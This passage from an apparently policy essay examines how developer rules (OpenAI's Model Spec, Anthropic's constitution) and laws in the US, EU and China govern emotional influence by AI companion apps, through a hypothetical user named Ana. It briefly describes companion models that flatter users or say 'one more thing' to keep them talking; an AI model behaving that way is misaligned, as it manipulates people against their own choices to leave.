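| Talks soothingly about her feelings after she has said "stop" | Allowed unless it is likely to lead to significant harm | Probably banned | Required if her emotions are extreme |

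### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), it reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Leading Ana through a breathing exercise would satisfy both. Saying "one more thing" to keep her talking at bedtime would work against her choice to leave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version philosophically and practically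 similar to the old one, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. Emotional influence raises many hard cases, such as a grieving user who asks to be cheered up for a month.

An older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October 2025, lists manipulation among the uses that the company "will not allow", in a passage about targeted or large-scale uses. It also ranks OpenAI's firmest rules first, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build apps on its models) and then instructions from users. Many defaults rank below users' instructions, so a user can change them by asking. Her consent can therefore affect much of what the model does, including how it talks to her, but it can't lift the firmest rules.

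This ranking matters if Ana's companion runs on another company's model. The app's maker can give the model instructions that Ana never sees and that outrank hers. OpenAI's 2025 text gives developers a lot of freedom, on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose business. Competition is weak protection against hidden influence, because users won't leave an app over something they haven't noticed.

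OpenAI has gone further on emotional reliance. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent, and adds tests for emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI uses the term for unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, and the model should respond by encouraging contact with other people and professional help. That gives Ana some protection from an assistant replacing her sister, though OpenAI both sets the standard and measures the result. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company clarified its rules on appropriate relational interactions for younger users in August 2026.

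Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution that it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with it. Anthropic publishes it partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. This helps users distinguish emotional effects the developer aimed for from by-products. If a model flatters users and its developer's rules forbid flattery, users can tell that the flattery is a fault and report it.

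Publishing general rules doesn't disclose a particular influence. Ana could read all the rules and still not know that tonight's question about her holiday was meant to cheer her up. A company could test each influence by asking whether it would be willing to tell her about it, including what the company gains. It would more easily admit that a joke was meant to lift her mood than that "one more thing" was meant to stop her from going to bed. But willingness to disclose isn't enough to justify an influence, because some companies might willingly announce that their characters beg users to stay.

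Developers enforce these documents themselves through training and testing, with imperfect results. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 text that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. A user who thinks a model has broken the rules can complain, but they provide no independent inspector to review her complaint.

### Whether an adult can bind herself

None of the bans and companion laws described here provides a procedure for an adult to authorise emotional influence in advance, or to make that authorisation binding even if she later refuses. Mental health law on advance directives concerns treatment by clinicians, so it doesn't provide one either. China comes closest, because a user of a companion service supplies an emergency contact when she signs up. But the Measures specify when the company must notify that contact, and she can't set her own conditions or ask to be warned first.

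These rules still allow Ana to write her page of instructions. How much effect it has depends on the company that runs the companion and on the underlying model. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same user. If Ana wrote "keep calming me even if I say stop" and then said "stop", the model should stop, which is the right outcome for any attempt to change her mood.

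This is the wrong outcome for her night limit, because typing "talk to me" at 3 a.m. would cancel it. The company could fix this by storing the limit as its own instruction, which would outrank anything she typed. But the limit would then hold only because the company had made it a product rule, and the company could change it without asking her. A contract that barred the company from changing the limit without notice would help.

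OpenAI's October 2026 revision updated these rules on conflicting instructions and added guidance on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. A model that followed this guidance well would have a reason to remind Ana of her page during a spell. It would also have more room to decide whether to believe her page or what she says during the spell, which is another reason to enforce her limits in ordinary software.

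### Minors, and adults who are vulnerable

Most of the American rules ban certain influences on children and leave adults to choose. This distinction is reasonable because a child is less able to see that a friendly AI belongs to a company with something to sell, and her parents can't read every conversation. A ban protects her even when she asks for the influence. An adult has a stronger claim to decide how to spend her time, and a universal ban would take comfort away from people who understand the product and want it.

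Age is only a rough measure of capacity, though. Capacity varies with the decision, and a 16-year-old may well understand a breathing exercise. Under the Dutch rules of 2008, a patient of that age could commit herself in advance to six weeks of compulsory treatment. New York's law would probably stop a 16-year-old from asking a chatbot to remember her panic attacks. But psychiatrists and a court were involved in the Dutch patient's case, and a company that can't assess millions of teenagers needs a simpler rule. A fixed age makes sense for intense warmth and simulated romance, but less sense for an exercise the user requests, which New York's law allows, or for following it up the next day.

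The main objection to letting adults choose is that many of them are vulnerable too. Just Security cites a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year, and argues that US law should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. A 70-year-old widow may be easier to keep in a conversation than her teenage grandson. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability covers adults only if their vulnerability comes from age, disability, or social or economic situation. A severe long-term mental illness might count as a disability, but loneliness after a divorce probably wouldn't.

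*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American rules with China's draft rules and attributes their differences to different views of the user. According to the paper, American law is based on the view that users should decide what kind of relationships they have with AI and accept the consequences, with intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese policy is based on the view that users are vulnerable in these relationships.

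One response is to give vulnerable adults special protection. The Measures require guidance and prominent warnings for elderly users. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a proposal for more precise regulation in China, criticises the Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and proposes adding mental state. This would protect people whom an age limit misses. But a company would have to judge each user's mental state, which means keeping sensitive records and acting on unreliable signs. If it used diagnoses instead, Ana would lose choices all year because of an illness that affects her judgement for a few weeks.

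It would be better to protect every adult from conduct that hardly anyone has a good reason to permit. China's rule on leaving does this by requiring an app to close when any user says goodbye. It protects the lonely widow, and it protects Ana both during a spell and on an ordinary evening, without either woman having to prove that she is vulnerable. Adults could still choose a role-play character that begs them to stay, as long as the app itself lets them leave.
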